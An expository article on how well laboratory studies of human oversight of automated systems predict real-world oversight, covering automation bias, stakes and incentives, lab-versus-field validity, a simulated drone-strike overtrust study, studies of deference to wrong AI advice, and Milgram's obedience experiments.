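# Laboratory experiments on human oversight of automated systems and how well they predict real oversight

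## What a laboratory study of human oversight leaves out

In human oversight of an automated system, a person checks what the system does and corrects or stops it when it errs. Pilots oversee autopilots, radiologists oversee software that marks suspicious spots on X-rays, and loan officers oversee programs that score credit applicants. Much of the research on oversight consists of experiments in which volunteers supervise a made-up machine for an hour or less. The external validity of a finding is the extent to which it holds for people, tasks, settings and times other than those studied. An experiment might find that a written warning makes students check an automated aid more often. That finding has external validity for nurses if the same warning works on them during a night shift.

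How well laboratory experiments predict real oversight matters because lawmakers rely on human overseers. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), those people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the organisation using the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027 in fields such as recruitment, credit and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products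 such as medical devices and lifts. A company can meet the formal requirements and still have an overseer who misses the system's errors. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) foresees experiments as one way to test whether oversight works, but much of the evidence so far comes from artificial tasks.

### A session and a job

*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes an ordinary experiment with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for small sums. Each worker goes through a demographic questionnaire, a colour-vision test, a page of instructions and a consent form, then plays a geological surveyor examining six sites for acidic soil. The soil samples are pictures of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and the worker has to choose the more common colour.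 An automated system helps, but it is not always accurate, so the worker must look at each sample as well. Workers are paid 4 Canadian dollars, plus 2 more if they get over 70% right.

In experiments like this, the experimenters decide when the machine errs. The 72 psychology students in *Transparent systems, opaque results* sat at their own computers for about 45 minutes, for course credit, while an aid recommended that they turn left, turn right or keep straight. On some trials the recommendation was deliberately wrong. Sessions usually end quickly. Participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) went through 160 rounds with an AI assistant that predicted whether a person was over or under 21. They then filled in a short survey and learned which round would decide whether they got a $6 bonus on top of their $6 base pay. Afterwards, the experimenters often explain the purpose of the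 study in a debriefing.

A bank loan officer who uses software to score applications may have done the job for years and will do it again tomorrow, with real applicants and a real manager. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied automated lending, found human judgement indispensable above all in ambiguous cases. These cases are ambiguous in a different way from a 51:49 mix of squares, which has a right answer that the experimenter knows. A bank may learn only years later whether a borderline applicant will repay, and if it refuses the loan, it never learns whether they would have.

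Seven differences between the session and the job matter for what follows.

- Stakes are what the overseer or others stand to lose or gain from the decision. *Interacting with fallible AI* offered €40 to the three best students expressly to create some risk. A loan officer's mistake can cost a family a house.
- Emotion is mostly absent from the session. Nobody fears coloured squares or lies awake over them.
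- Colleagues and superiors are missing too. Online participants work alone. In a bank somebody chose the software, somebody else sets the lending targets, and an officer who often overrides the score may have to explain why.
- Training shrinks to a page of instructions. What online participants do have is practice at being participants: *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that ask clarifying questions, admitted only people with at least 200 earlier studies behind them.
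- Length of exposure is short. Half the participants in *Is That Clear?* finished within 17 minutes. At work an overseer may spend years with one system, long enough to grow bored with it or to learn where it fails.
- Errors are frequent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes a briefing which tells mock overseers that organisations use AI systems only if they are very good at their task, and that this makes errors hard to spot. Few experimenters can afford such rarity. If a machine erred once in a thousand outputs, about 85 in every 100 people who sat through 160 rounds would never meet an error.
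- Participants know that somebody is studying them. The instructions in *Is That Clear?* never mentioned errors, which removes one cue, but the participants had still signed up for a study.

Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, objects that scholars try to draw general findings from "highly stylised experiments and simulations". (ADM stands for automated decision-making.) Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe the controlled studies as "mostly artificial verification tasks using proxy measures". A proxy measure is something easy to count, such as how often a participant agrees with the aid, that stands in for what researchers want to measure. About a third of the experiments that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed used a simulated AI instead of a working one. The review also warns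 against generalising from online workers who do unfamiliar, low-stakes tasks.

Calling these experiments artificial is fair, but it does not establish whether oversight is better or worse at work than in the laboratory. A participant with no training and nothing at stake may do worse than a professional. However, the participant also knows that the aid errs, encounters its errors every few minutes and is being watched, all of which should help. Research outside the laboratory does not necessarily settle the question either. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how they supervise AI agents, but such interviews cannot show how many faults the developers miss.

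### Resemblance, validity and automation bias

Fidelity is how closely a simulation copies the look, equipment and events of the real setting. A cockpit mock-up with working switches has more of it than a drawing of a cockpit on a screen. Some details make a simulation look realistic without affecting the task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, 73 students chose uninhabited vehicles for 150 missions, and each time they saw a mission statement that the experimenters had added for appearance and that had no bearing on the right choice. Greater fidelity also does not necessarily make behaviour more lifelike, as Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016) point out from earlier work on driving simulators in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance*.

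Researchers judge whether behaviour in a simulator matches real behaviour using a distinction from Blaauw (1982), *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*. A simulation has absolute validity when it gives the same numerical values as the real setting, and relative validity when it gives the same direction or ranking of effects but not the same values. Suppose that overseers in a simulator miss 20% of a machine's errors when rested and 40% when tired, while at work they miss 5% and 10%. The simulator results correctly show that tired overseers miss more errors, so they have relative validity, but the percentages are four times too high, so they lack absolute validity. Some researchers, including Klüver and colleagues, define relative validity more strictly and also require the difference between conditions to be equal. This simulator would fail that test because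 the difference is 20 percentage points in the simulator and 5 at work. Blaauw's looser definition suits oversight research better, since few studies of overseers can be matched to a real setting closely enough to apply the stricter one.

How closely a study's results must match real oversight depends on how they will be used. A designer choosing between two warning screens needs to know only which works better, but an engineer deciding how much notice a driver gets before the car hands back control needs an accurate number of seconds.

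Oversight experiments most often look for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. This can lead to an omission error, in which a person fails to act on a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. It can also lead to a commission error, in which a person follows the machine's wrong instruction or advice, as when a student in the steering task turns left on a bad recommendation. The AI Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the ...", as quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Overseers may be aware of this tendency without resisting it, and experiments can test whether awareness leads to resistance.

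### What an experiment can claim

One sound experiment is enough to show that automation bias can occur. A claim that some condition makes it stronger or weaker requires relative validity, and a claim about how large it is among working overseers requires absolute validity.

Psychologist Douglas Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983) argues that critics who fault a study for its artificial setting often mistake its purpose. An experimenter may want to find out whether something can happen at all, or to test a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory. An experimenter may also show the strength of an effect by producing it under unnatural conditions that should prevent it, or create conditions that don't exist in ordinary life to see what people do in them. None of these purposes requires participants who resemble the public.

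Mook's argument works well against sweeping assurances about human oversight. If a company claims that a person watching a machine will always catch its errors, an experiment in which students miss obvious errors refutes the claim. The artificial setting can even strengthen the result, because students who have been warned about errors and see many of them in a short session have an easier task than someone in the fourth hour of a shift. The company could reply that the students had little reason to try, and only a study with higher stakes could answer that objection. Mook's argument also does not help a hospital predict how many tumours its radiologists will miss after it introduces diagnostic software. Mook accepted that findings are ultimately interesting because they help people understand everyday life.

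### From the laboratory to the natural field experiment

Economists classify experiments by how closely they resemble a laboratory study, based on who takes part, in what environment, and whether participants know about the study. Glenn Harrison and John List proposed this classification in 2004, and List (2026) expressed it mathematically in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*.

A laboratory experiment puts a convenient group of people, usually students, into a situation that the researcher has built, and they know it is a study. An artefactual field experiment keeps the built situation but recruits people who work in the relevant field. In a European Commission experiment close to this type, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals followed the recommendations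 just as readily whether or not the AI was programmed to be fair (EU Policy Lab, 2025). A framed field experiment studies such people doing their usual tasks for real rewards, though they still know about the study. For instance, loan officers might agree to let researchers vary the screen on which they handle their own bank's applications. In a natural field experiment, the bank would vary the screen at random and the officers would not know about the study.

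List measures each design against the effect in the natural setting, where "effect" means the average difference that a treatment makes, such as the new screen against the old one. For a laboratory study the gap has four parts:

laboratory effect − natural effect = Δ(people) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

An artefactual field experiment removes the first part, a framed one removes the first two, and a natural one removes all four. The participation term is included because people who know about a study can decline it, and those who accept tend to expect more from it or to have less valuable other uses for their time.

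For the awareness term List uses a simple model of choice, in which a person picks the action with the highest value of

U = (1 − ψ) · π + ψ · M

Here π is what the action brings in money or convenience, M is how it looks morally or to an onlooker, and ψ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on looking good. List assumes that ψ rises when people know that researchers are watching. He illustrates this with the dictator game, in which one person receives money and may give some of it to a stranger. In the usual laboratory version, 60 to 80% of people give something. When the players had first earned the money and were fully anonymous, over 95% gave nothing. The same model would fit an overseer who checks each output carefully for a researcher but skims them on an ordinary workday.

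Some distortions cancel because the formula uses differences between conditions. If a researcher's presence makes everyone catch ten more errors in a hundred with both the old screen and the new one, the laboratory's miss rates are wrong, but the measured effect of the new screen is unchanged. This is one reason to expect relative validity more often than absolute validity.

The formula is hard to apply, however, because the effect of experience can depend on the environment. One of List's examples concerns the winner's curse, the tendency to win an auction by overestimating what the prize is worth. Professional bidders made this mistake in an unfamiliar laboratory format but avoided it when the format matched the auctions they knew. Researchers therefore can't measure the gap due to people in one study and subtract it from the result of another. For overseers, the environment also includes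 several factors, such as stakes, colleagues, length of exposure and frequency of errors. If a study moves professionals from a mock task to their own desks, all of these change together, and researchers can't tell which of them mattered.

List defends laboratory experiments. In a laboratory, the researcher can keep participants from influencing one another, make sure that each gets the intended treatment, and record everything they do. In a working bank, officers discuss the new screen with one another, some ignore it, and some leave. Oversight is also harder to study at work. An experimenter who plants the errors knows which outputs are wrong, but at work there may be nobody who does. And a natural field experiment provides evidence only about its own setting. List gives the example of a retailer that runs an experiment on customers in Atlanta in 2026. Anyone who wanted to apply the results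 to Phoenix in 2030 would have more work to do.

### How often laboratory and field agree

In *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999) compared laboratory and field results using meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies on one topic. They found 38 pairs of laboratory and field effects in 21 meta-analyses, on topics from aggression to leadership and memory. The correlation between the paired effects was .73, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation and 0 would be none. They concluded that the laboratory had on the whole produced truths rather than trivialities. Effects that agreed in direction could still differ in size. For example, social loafing, people's tendency to work less hard in a group, was about half as strong in the field as in the laboratory (0.25 against 0.47 standard deviations).

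Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, repeated the exercise with 217 pairs from 82 meta-analyses. The overall correlation was almost the same, .71, after he excluded one extreme pair, and .64 with it included. The correlation varied a great deal between subfields.

| Subfield | Pairs | Correlation of laboratory and field effects | Effects that changed sign in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
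| Work (industrial-organisational) psychology | 72 | .89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality psychology | 22 | .83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social psychology | 80 | .53 | 21 of 80 |
| All subfields | 216 | .71 | 30 of 215 |

Overall, 14% of effects changed sign between the laboratory and the field, meaning that something helped in one setting and did harm in the other. Most of these effects were small in the laboratory. The sign changed for 22.7% of small laboratory effects, 6.1% of medium ones and 2.6% of large ones. Without work psychology, the overall correlation between laboratory and field effects drops to .55.

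A high correlation means that strong laboratory effects tend to be strong in the field, but their sizes can still differ. The correlation would be perfect even if every laboratory effect were exactly double its field counterpart. Mitchell therefore also looked at the differences between laboratory and field effects. These averaged .01, compared with a typical effect of .17, so laboratory effects were not consistently larger or smaller. But the differences had a standard deviation of .18, so the laboratory result for any single topic could easily be off by as much as a typical effect.

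Both comparisons probably overstate somewhat how well laboratory results hold up in the field, since only topics with a long run of successful studies attract meta-analyses. Neither has a category for people who supervise machines, and it is unclear which row of the table they belong in. Checking a machine's output is a task at work, which suggests the first row, where the results are reassuring. How an overseer responds to an insistent superior or a frightening emergency is closer to social psychology, where about a quarter of the effects reversed. Mitchell suspects that work psychologists do better because they try to bring the workplace into the laboratory, while social psychologists try to produce the same feelings by other means. He told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, that external validity has to be assessed "finding by finding, setting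 by setting".

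## Imagined deaths and real money as substitutes for stakes

One objection to oversight experiments is that participants have little reason to try. Researchers cannot put real lives at risk to raise the stakes, so they use substitutes. Some ask participants to imagine that a mistake will kill somebody. Others pay for right answers and sometimes charge for wrong ones.

### A simulated drone strike

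In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) used imagined deaths as stakes. Participants played the operator of a military drone that flew itself to 12 destinations, some occupied by violent enemies and the others by civilian allies. Participants had to kill the enemies and spare the civilians, with advice from a robot.

The researchers first showed participants a slideshow of innocent civilians (including children), a drone firing a missile, and the devastation after a strike. They asked participants to take the task as seriously as possible and told them that any enemies left alive would go on to kill civilians, so they could not protect civilians simply by never firing. Participants then completed 12 trials.

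1. Eight grey aerial pictures of buildings appeared for 650 milliseconds each, a little over five seconds in all. Four carried a tick, which meant enemies, and four carried a tilde (~), which meant allies.
2. One of the pictures came back without its symbol. The participant said which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. The robot agreed or disagreed.
4. The participant chose again, and rated their confidence again.
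5. The robot repeated its opinion, and the participant either fired a missile or withdrew. If they fired, an animation showed the site exploding.

The robot had introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decisions were theirs. In fact its advice was random, and it disagreed on half the trials whether or not the participant was right. Participants got no feedback during the task on whether they or the robot had been correct.

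In the first experiment, 135 students did the task for course credit with either a life-sized humanoid robot or a projection of one. In the second, 423 American adults did it online for $4.50 with one of three on-screen robots.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First judgements that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Judgements reversed after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Judgements reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
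| Judgements correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first judgement, after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

In the second experiment, participants whom the robot had contradicted ended up less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance mattered little, and its physical presence did not affect how often students changed their minds. Online, the two robots that talked during the task changed people's minds in about 68 to 69% of disagreements, compared with 65% for the one that gave its opinion in a text box.

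### Was the deference blind?

A reversal rate of 58.3% could mean that participants followed the robot without thinking, or that they followed it mainly when their own memory was poor. The figures for the first experiment make it possible to tell these apart. Let *a* be the share of correct first judgements that participants reversed when the robot disagreed, and *b* the share of incorrect ones. The robot disagreed without regard to accuracy, so about 72.1% of the judgements it disputed should have been correct. All the reversals together then give

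0.721*a* + 0.279*b* = 0.583

A final judgement was correct if the participant kept a correct first judgement or abandoned an incorrect one, which gives

0.721(1 − *a*) + 0.279*b* = 0.538

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves 1.442*a* = 0.766, so *a* is about 0.53 and *b* is about 0.72. This means participants reversed roughly 53% of their correct judgements and 72% of their incorrect ones.

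People who deferred blindly would have reversed their correct and incorrect judgements equally often. If participants had reversed 58.3% of each, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been 46%, and if they had always obeyed the robot it would have been 28%. Their actual accuracy was 53.8%, so they still relied partly on their own memories. Consistent with this, those who kept their judgement had started with an average confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who gave way. Even so, participants reversed more than half of their correct judgements.

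The same calculation does not work for the second experiment. It would imply that people reversed correct judgements more often than incorrect ones, but Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite using a statistical model of the individual trials. The share of correct first judgements may have differed between trials where the robot agreed and trials where it disagreed.

Holbrook and colleagues describe the result as overtrust, and suggest that participants might have recognised a faulty robot from how often it disagreed with them, but 12 trials gave them little chance to do so. Two independent judges who are each right 72.1% of the time will disagree on about 40% of trials, or roughly five in 12, and the random robot disagreed on six. Participants could hardly have told it from a partner as good as themselves, and many thought it was better. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's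 ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. This belief was false, but it was reasonable for somebody who held it to reverse an uncertain judgement.

The experiments therefore support the conclusion that people often defer to a machine presented as having some competence when they are unsure and cannot check either their own answer or the machine's record. This is a narrower conclusion than blind obedience. Some real overseers are in the same position, such as a loan officer who never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, but an overseer who sees the machine's mistakes every week is not.

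### Did participants feel the stakes?

Participants said in questionnaires that they had taken the task seriously, and students said the same in interviews afterwards. The questionnaire answers from the second experiment are weak evidence, because the researchers kept only people who reported taking the task seriously.

Participants' choices are better evidence. In both experiments, they were less willing to reverse a judgement that a site held civilians than one that it held enemies. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign that participants were engaged and reluctant even to simulate killing. They suggest that real decision-makers might resist bad advice to do harm more than bad advice to refrain from it.

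But a participant who felt nothing could have made the same choices. After the slideshow, all the participants knew which mistake the researchers regarded as terrible, and they gave up nothing by sparing imaginary civilians. Camerer and Hogarth (1999), in *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments*, reviewed 74 experiments that varied payment and found that people tend to make themselves look better in hypothetical choices, saying they would be more generous and more willing to take risks than they are when real money depends on the choice.

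A more basic limitation is that the researchers varied the robot but not the stakes. Every participant saw the slideshow, and no group sorted the same pictures without any mention of killing. It is therefore impossible to say whether the imagined deaths made people more careful, made them rely more on the robot, or had no effect. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task "could not be described as particularly stressful" and that it bears no resemblance to how armed forces identify targets. They recommend that later studies use more immersive methods, such as virtual reality, and recruit soldiers, police officers or emergency medical staff.

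Imagined stakes are even weaker when the temptation to neglect oversight is also imagined. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot fed their beloved cat at home. Each day, they chose between an excursion out of telephone contact and a dull drive to a village where they could check on the cat and call for help if necessary. The robot worked almost flawlessly until the fourth week, when it failed on three consecutive days. The cat died if the participant went on excursions on those days. People checked less and less as the robot's successes accumulated.

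That trend could plausibly hold in real oversight, because participants did experience a run of successes, even if only on video. The number who let the cat die is much less informative, because participants, unlike a real owner, had no cat to lose and no excursion to enjoy.

### What a month's income buys

Economists usually pay participants according to how well they do, because they expect people to think harder for money. Psychologists more often assume that volunteers try hard anyway. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments and concluded that both assumptions were sometimes right, but that payment most often made no difference to average performance. They warned that they had not selected the experiments systematically.

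One explanation for the mixed effects of payment is that it can increase effort, but effort improves performance only if the task responds to it and the person has the necessary skills. In a 1992 experiment by Libby and Lipe, for example, participants studied 28 accounting controls, such as a rule for dealing with spoiled cheques. Some received 10 cents for each control they remembered, with a bonus for the top five performers. They worked about three minutes longer than people on a flat fee and recalled 12.0 controls instead of 9.8. When participants only had to recognise the controls on a list, payment made almost no difference (16.3 against 15.8).

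Most such payments are small, so it is unclear whether large enough ones would prevent mistakes. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford large bonuses. Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then two of another kind for a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was 108% of the median student's monthly income. The computer picked one of the second two questions at random, and the student received the bonus if their answer to it was right.

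The researchers used four kinds of question that people reliably get wrong.

- Base-rate questions ask for the probability of something rare after a positive test. In one, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. The chance that a woman with a positive result has cancer is only about 7.8%, but most people answer far too high.
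- The Wason selection task asks which cards a person must turn over to test a rule. In the familiar version, the participant enforces a drinking age of 18 and has to check the person drinking beer and the person aged 16. The abstract version uses numbers and colours.
- The Cognitive Reflection Test has questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.
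- Anchoring questions test whether an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Students generated a number from their phone number and year of birth, then estimated, for instance, how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter.

The very large bonus made students work longer on every kind of question, by 39% on average. It did much less for their answers.

| Task | Extra time with the very large bonus | Correct with the standard bonus | Change with the very large bonus (percentage points) |
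|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 35% | 38% | +9.9 |
| Base rates, as probabilities | 47% | 11% | −2.7 |
| Base rates, as frequencies with a diagram | 52% | 25% | +7.5 |
| Card selection, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 |
| Card selection, drinking age | 28% | 59% | +2.8 |

Only the improvement on the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. On the anchoring questions, students took 24% longer, and the irrelevant number shifted their estimates just as strongly as before. The study was large enough to rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract tasks, but it could not rule out a gain of 14 to 18 points on the more intuitive versions.

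Enke and colleagues conclude that these errors come less from laziness than from not knowing how to approach the problem. A person who stops to check their work on the Cognitive Reflection Test can see that the tempting answer is wrong, but extra time may not help someone who does not know how to combine the numbers in a base-rate question. Among students offered the same pay, an extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer.

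The base-rate questions resemble a common problem in oversight. An overseer who receives an alert from an automated system must judge how likely it is to be genuine, and if real problems are rare, most alerts may be false. Multiplying the bonus by 100 did not help students with the probability version. At the standard bonus, 11% of answers to that version were correct, compared with 25% when the problem was presented as frequencies with a diagram. For errors of this kind, a hospital would probably gain more from changing the display than from raising the stakes, because its staff presumably care about their patients already but lack a method for working out the answer.

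When an overseer fails to open a file or read an output, the problem is a lack of effort. Camerer and Hogarth found that payment helped most on memory and clerical tasks, where attention and diligence are enough. An unpaid experiment may therefore exaggerate how often people skip a check, while giving a more accurate estimate of how often they check and still reach the wrong conclusion.

### When payment makes people worse

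More effort can also lead people to interfere with a machine that works. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986), in which participants saw the grades of 20 students and predicted which of them had won honours. The researchers told participants that a simple formula was right 70% of the time and warned them that it was hard to beat. Unpaid participants mostly used the formula and were right 66% of the time. Participants who earned 10 cents for each correct prediction tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time.

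The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many of the studies in which payment hurt performance are disputable. Still, it shows why the number of overrides is a poor measure of oversight. More overrides under higher stakes improve oversight only if people override the system's errors more than its correct outputs.

Very large rewards can also make people perform worse. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues report this effect, "with some important exceptions", in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (2009). They ran experiments at MIT, at the University of Chicago and in rural India, with rewards that ranged from small to very large relative to participants' normal pay. The tasks called on creativity, memory and motor skill, and included throwing darts and memorising sequences. Enke and colleagues found no such general decline, but their students worked on short written puzzles and had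 more time than they needed.

Reviewing a loan application at a desk is more like the Nairobi puzzles, while taking over a failing machine within seconds is more like the tasks that people did badly at when a lot of money depended on them. A low-stakes experiment might therefore make overseers look more careless than they are in the first situation and more capable than they are in the second.

### Paying people to resist bad AI advice

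None of these payment studies involved advice from AI. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) said the effect of incentives on people who make decisions with AI was still largely unexplored. Two sets of experiments examined it directly in 2026.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked online participants six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which the researchers chose partly because it answered nearly all of these questions wrongly, while better models got many of them right. They wanted bad advice so that following it could not count as sensible delegation.

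Three of the five experiments included payment. Half the participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. The researchers stated this rule once in the first of these experiments (812 people) and at every question in the second (843) and third (853). In the third, they also displayed the AI's advice automatically instead of on request.

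| Experiment | Payment | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated once | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Rule repeated | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Rule repeated, advice automatic | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

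Payment made people with access to AI more accurate in all three experiments. Where they could choose, they also asked for its advice less often, 4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3 when the researchers repeated the rule. But they remained much less accurate than people without AI. In the second and third experiments, payment recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to bad advice. In the first it recovered hardly any, because it helped people without AI nearly as much.

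Payment did less to change AI's effect on how often people declined to answer. AI made people decline far less often whether or not they were paid, and payment made them decline slightly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to say they didn't know, but the two effects were largely independent.

This cost the participants money. When a right answer earns as much as a wrong one costs, answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that repeated the rule, paid participants with AI got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. They lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for paid participants without AI. People who could consult the AI lost more because they believed it. In the one experiment that measured confidence,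 access to AI raised confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100 among unpaid participants, and from 38 to 74 among paid ones.

The questions were trivia, the sums were small and the AI was nearly always wrong, so these percentages would not apply to an office where the software is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues say they do not know what effect larger stakes, or a threat to people's reputations, would have.

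Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an assistant that was right on some questions and wrong on others, so they could see whether people became more discerning or merely more suspicious. In the experiment on payment, 450 online participants answered questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The other group got no bonuses or feedback.

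Among people who consulted the assistant, those with pay and feedback rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% compared with 87.6%). They were better at telling good advice from bad, unlike the participants who abandoned the honours formula, but they still followed wrong advice more than half the time.

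Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so pay may have contributed little to the improvement. Feedback showed participants that the assistant made mistakes, which the drone operators had no way to discover. Pay and feedback also helped participants when they answered without the assistant, raising accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2%. On questions where the assistant was wrong, accuracy rose from 30.7% to 45.5%, so the gap between the two did not shrink.

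### Effort and moral weight

Money can stand in for one part of real stakes, the reason to make an effort. With money at stake, the Nairobi students spent longer on their answers, and the film participants consulted the AI less. Paid participants deferred less but still deferred often, which largely rules out lack of incentive as the only reason people defer to bad advice. How often people defer is less certain, since pay and feedback together cut the share of wrong answers that Shaw and Nave's participants accepted from 80% to 58%. A percentage from an unpaid experiment is therefore a poor forecast for people who have a reason to be careful.

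Money is a worse substitute for harm to somebody else. In all of these experiments, the person who made the mistake bore the cost. When a loan officer wrongly rejects an applicant, most of the harm falls on the applicant, though the officer may feel guilty. An experimenter could get somewhat closer to this by taking money from a charity for each error, but few people would feel as bad about that as about a family losing its home. Guilt might make an overseer check more carefully, or it might make the machine's recommendation more attractive. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that a robot may let people share blame and guilt for a bad outcome.

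Blame at work also differs from the fines in the film experiments, where a wrong answer cost 10 cents whether the participant had thought of it or copied it from the AI. An overseer who overrides a correct system may have to justify the mistake much more than one who goes along with a faulty system, because in the second case the software was wrong too. An experimenter could imitate this by charging more for errors made against the machine's advice. That would reproduce the employee's incentives, but not the experience of answering to a manager. Experimenters can also hold participants accountable for their accuracy in person, which creates social pressure that a 10-cent fine lacks.

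Finally, participants can win back money. Someone who loses 10 cents on one question may recover it on the next, so it makes sense for them to think about their average result. An overseer whose mistake kills a patient can't make up for it later, so an overseer facing that risk might want to wait, ask a colleague or refuse to decide. The drone task allowed none of these. Participants had to fire or withdraw, and were told that either choice could kill civilians. Fear is also missing from these experiments, and researchers have had to stage emergencies to produce it.

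## Pressure from an authority in obedience experiments and on hospital wards

An overseer who wants to stop a system may have to defy the manager who bought it or the expert who vouches for it. Few experiments on automation include such an authority figure. But psychologists have studied for more than sixty years whether people will harm someone when ordered to, and have argued for almost as long about whether the laboratory results hold elsewhere.

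### Milgram's experiments

In 1961 and 1962 Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, invited volunteers to what he called a study of punishment and learning. A rigged draw made each volunteer the "teacher" and Milgram's accomplice the "learner". The teacher tested the learner's memory for pairs of words and gave him an electric shock for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The shocks were fake and the learner was acting. In the first version, the learner sat in another room, banged on the wall at 300 and 315 volts, and then fell silent. When teachers hesitated, an experimenter told them to go on. Of the 40 volunteers, 26 (65%) continued to the last switch, at 450 volts.

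The 65% that became famous as a measure of human obedience comes from one version of the experiment. Milgram ran 23 variations with 780 participants, according to *Meta-Milgram*, and *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) points out that only some of them led a clear majority to give every shock. Teachers refused more often when the learner was closer to them, and in one variation they had to force his hand onto the shock machine. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026) cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure beforehand to get high compliance. A rate obtained that way can show that ordinary people are capable of such obedience, one of the purposes Mook defended, but it can't predict how many nurses or loan officers would obey.

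A later study, *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, tested whether participants in the teacher's role would still obey if they expected to change places with the learner and receive shocks for their own mistakes. Nearly all of the 20 who expected this kept pressing the switches, as did nearly all of the 20 who did not. The groups were small, but fear of retaliation evidently did not reduce obedience by much.

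### Did the teachers believe in the shocks?

Milgram maintained that his deception had worked. Gina Perry, a historian of science, found an unpublished analysis in his archive in which his assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants' belief in the shocks with their behaviour. Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2019) reanalysed it in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram’s Obedience Experiments*. In 18 of the 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave lower shocks on average than people who did not. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, reports that the data came from 656 questionnaires and that 56% of the participants had refused to continue at some point. Perry told Dolan that believers were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. An earlier study of 91 conversations, recorded straight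 after the sessions, similarly found that most obedient participants explained that they had not thought the shocks were harming the learner.

Other researchers who have reanalysed Milgram's data disagree, writing in Scientific American's *Milgram’s Infamous Shock Studies Still Hold Lessons for Confronting Authoritarianism* that participants overwhelmingly affirmed their belief in the shocks. Part of the disagreement is about how to count doubters. Milgram reported in his book *Obedience to Authority* (1974) that 56% of participants fully believed in the shocks, while another 24% had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real. Believers therefore make up 56% or 80% of participants, depending on whether the second group is included.

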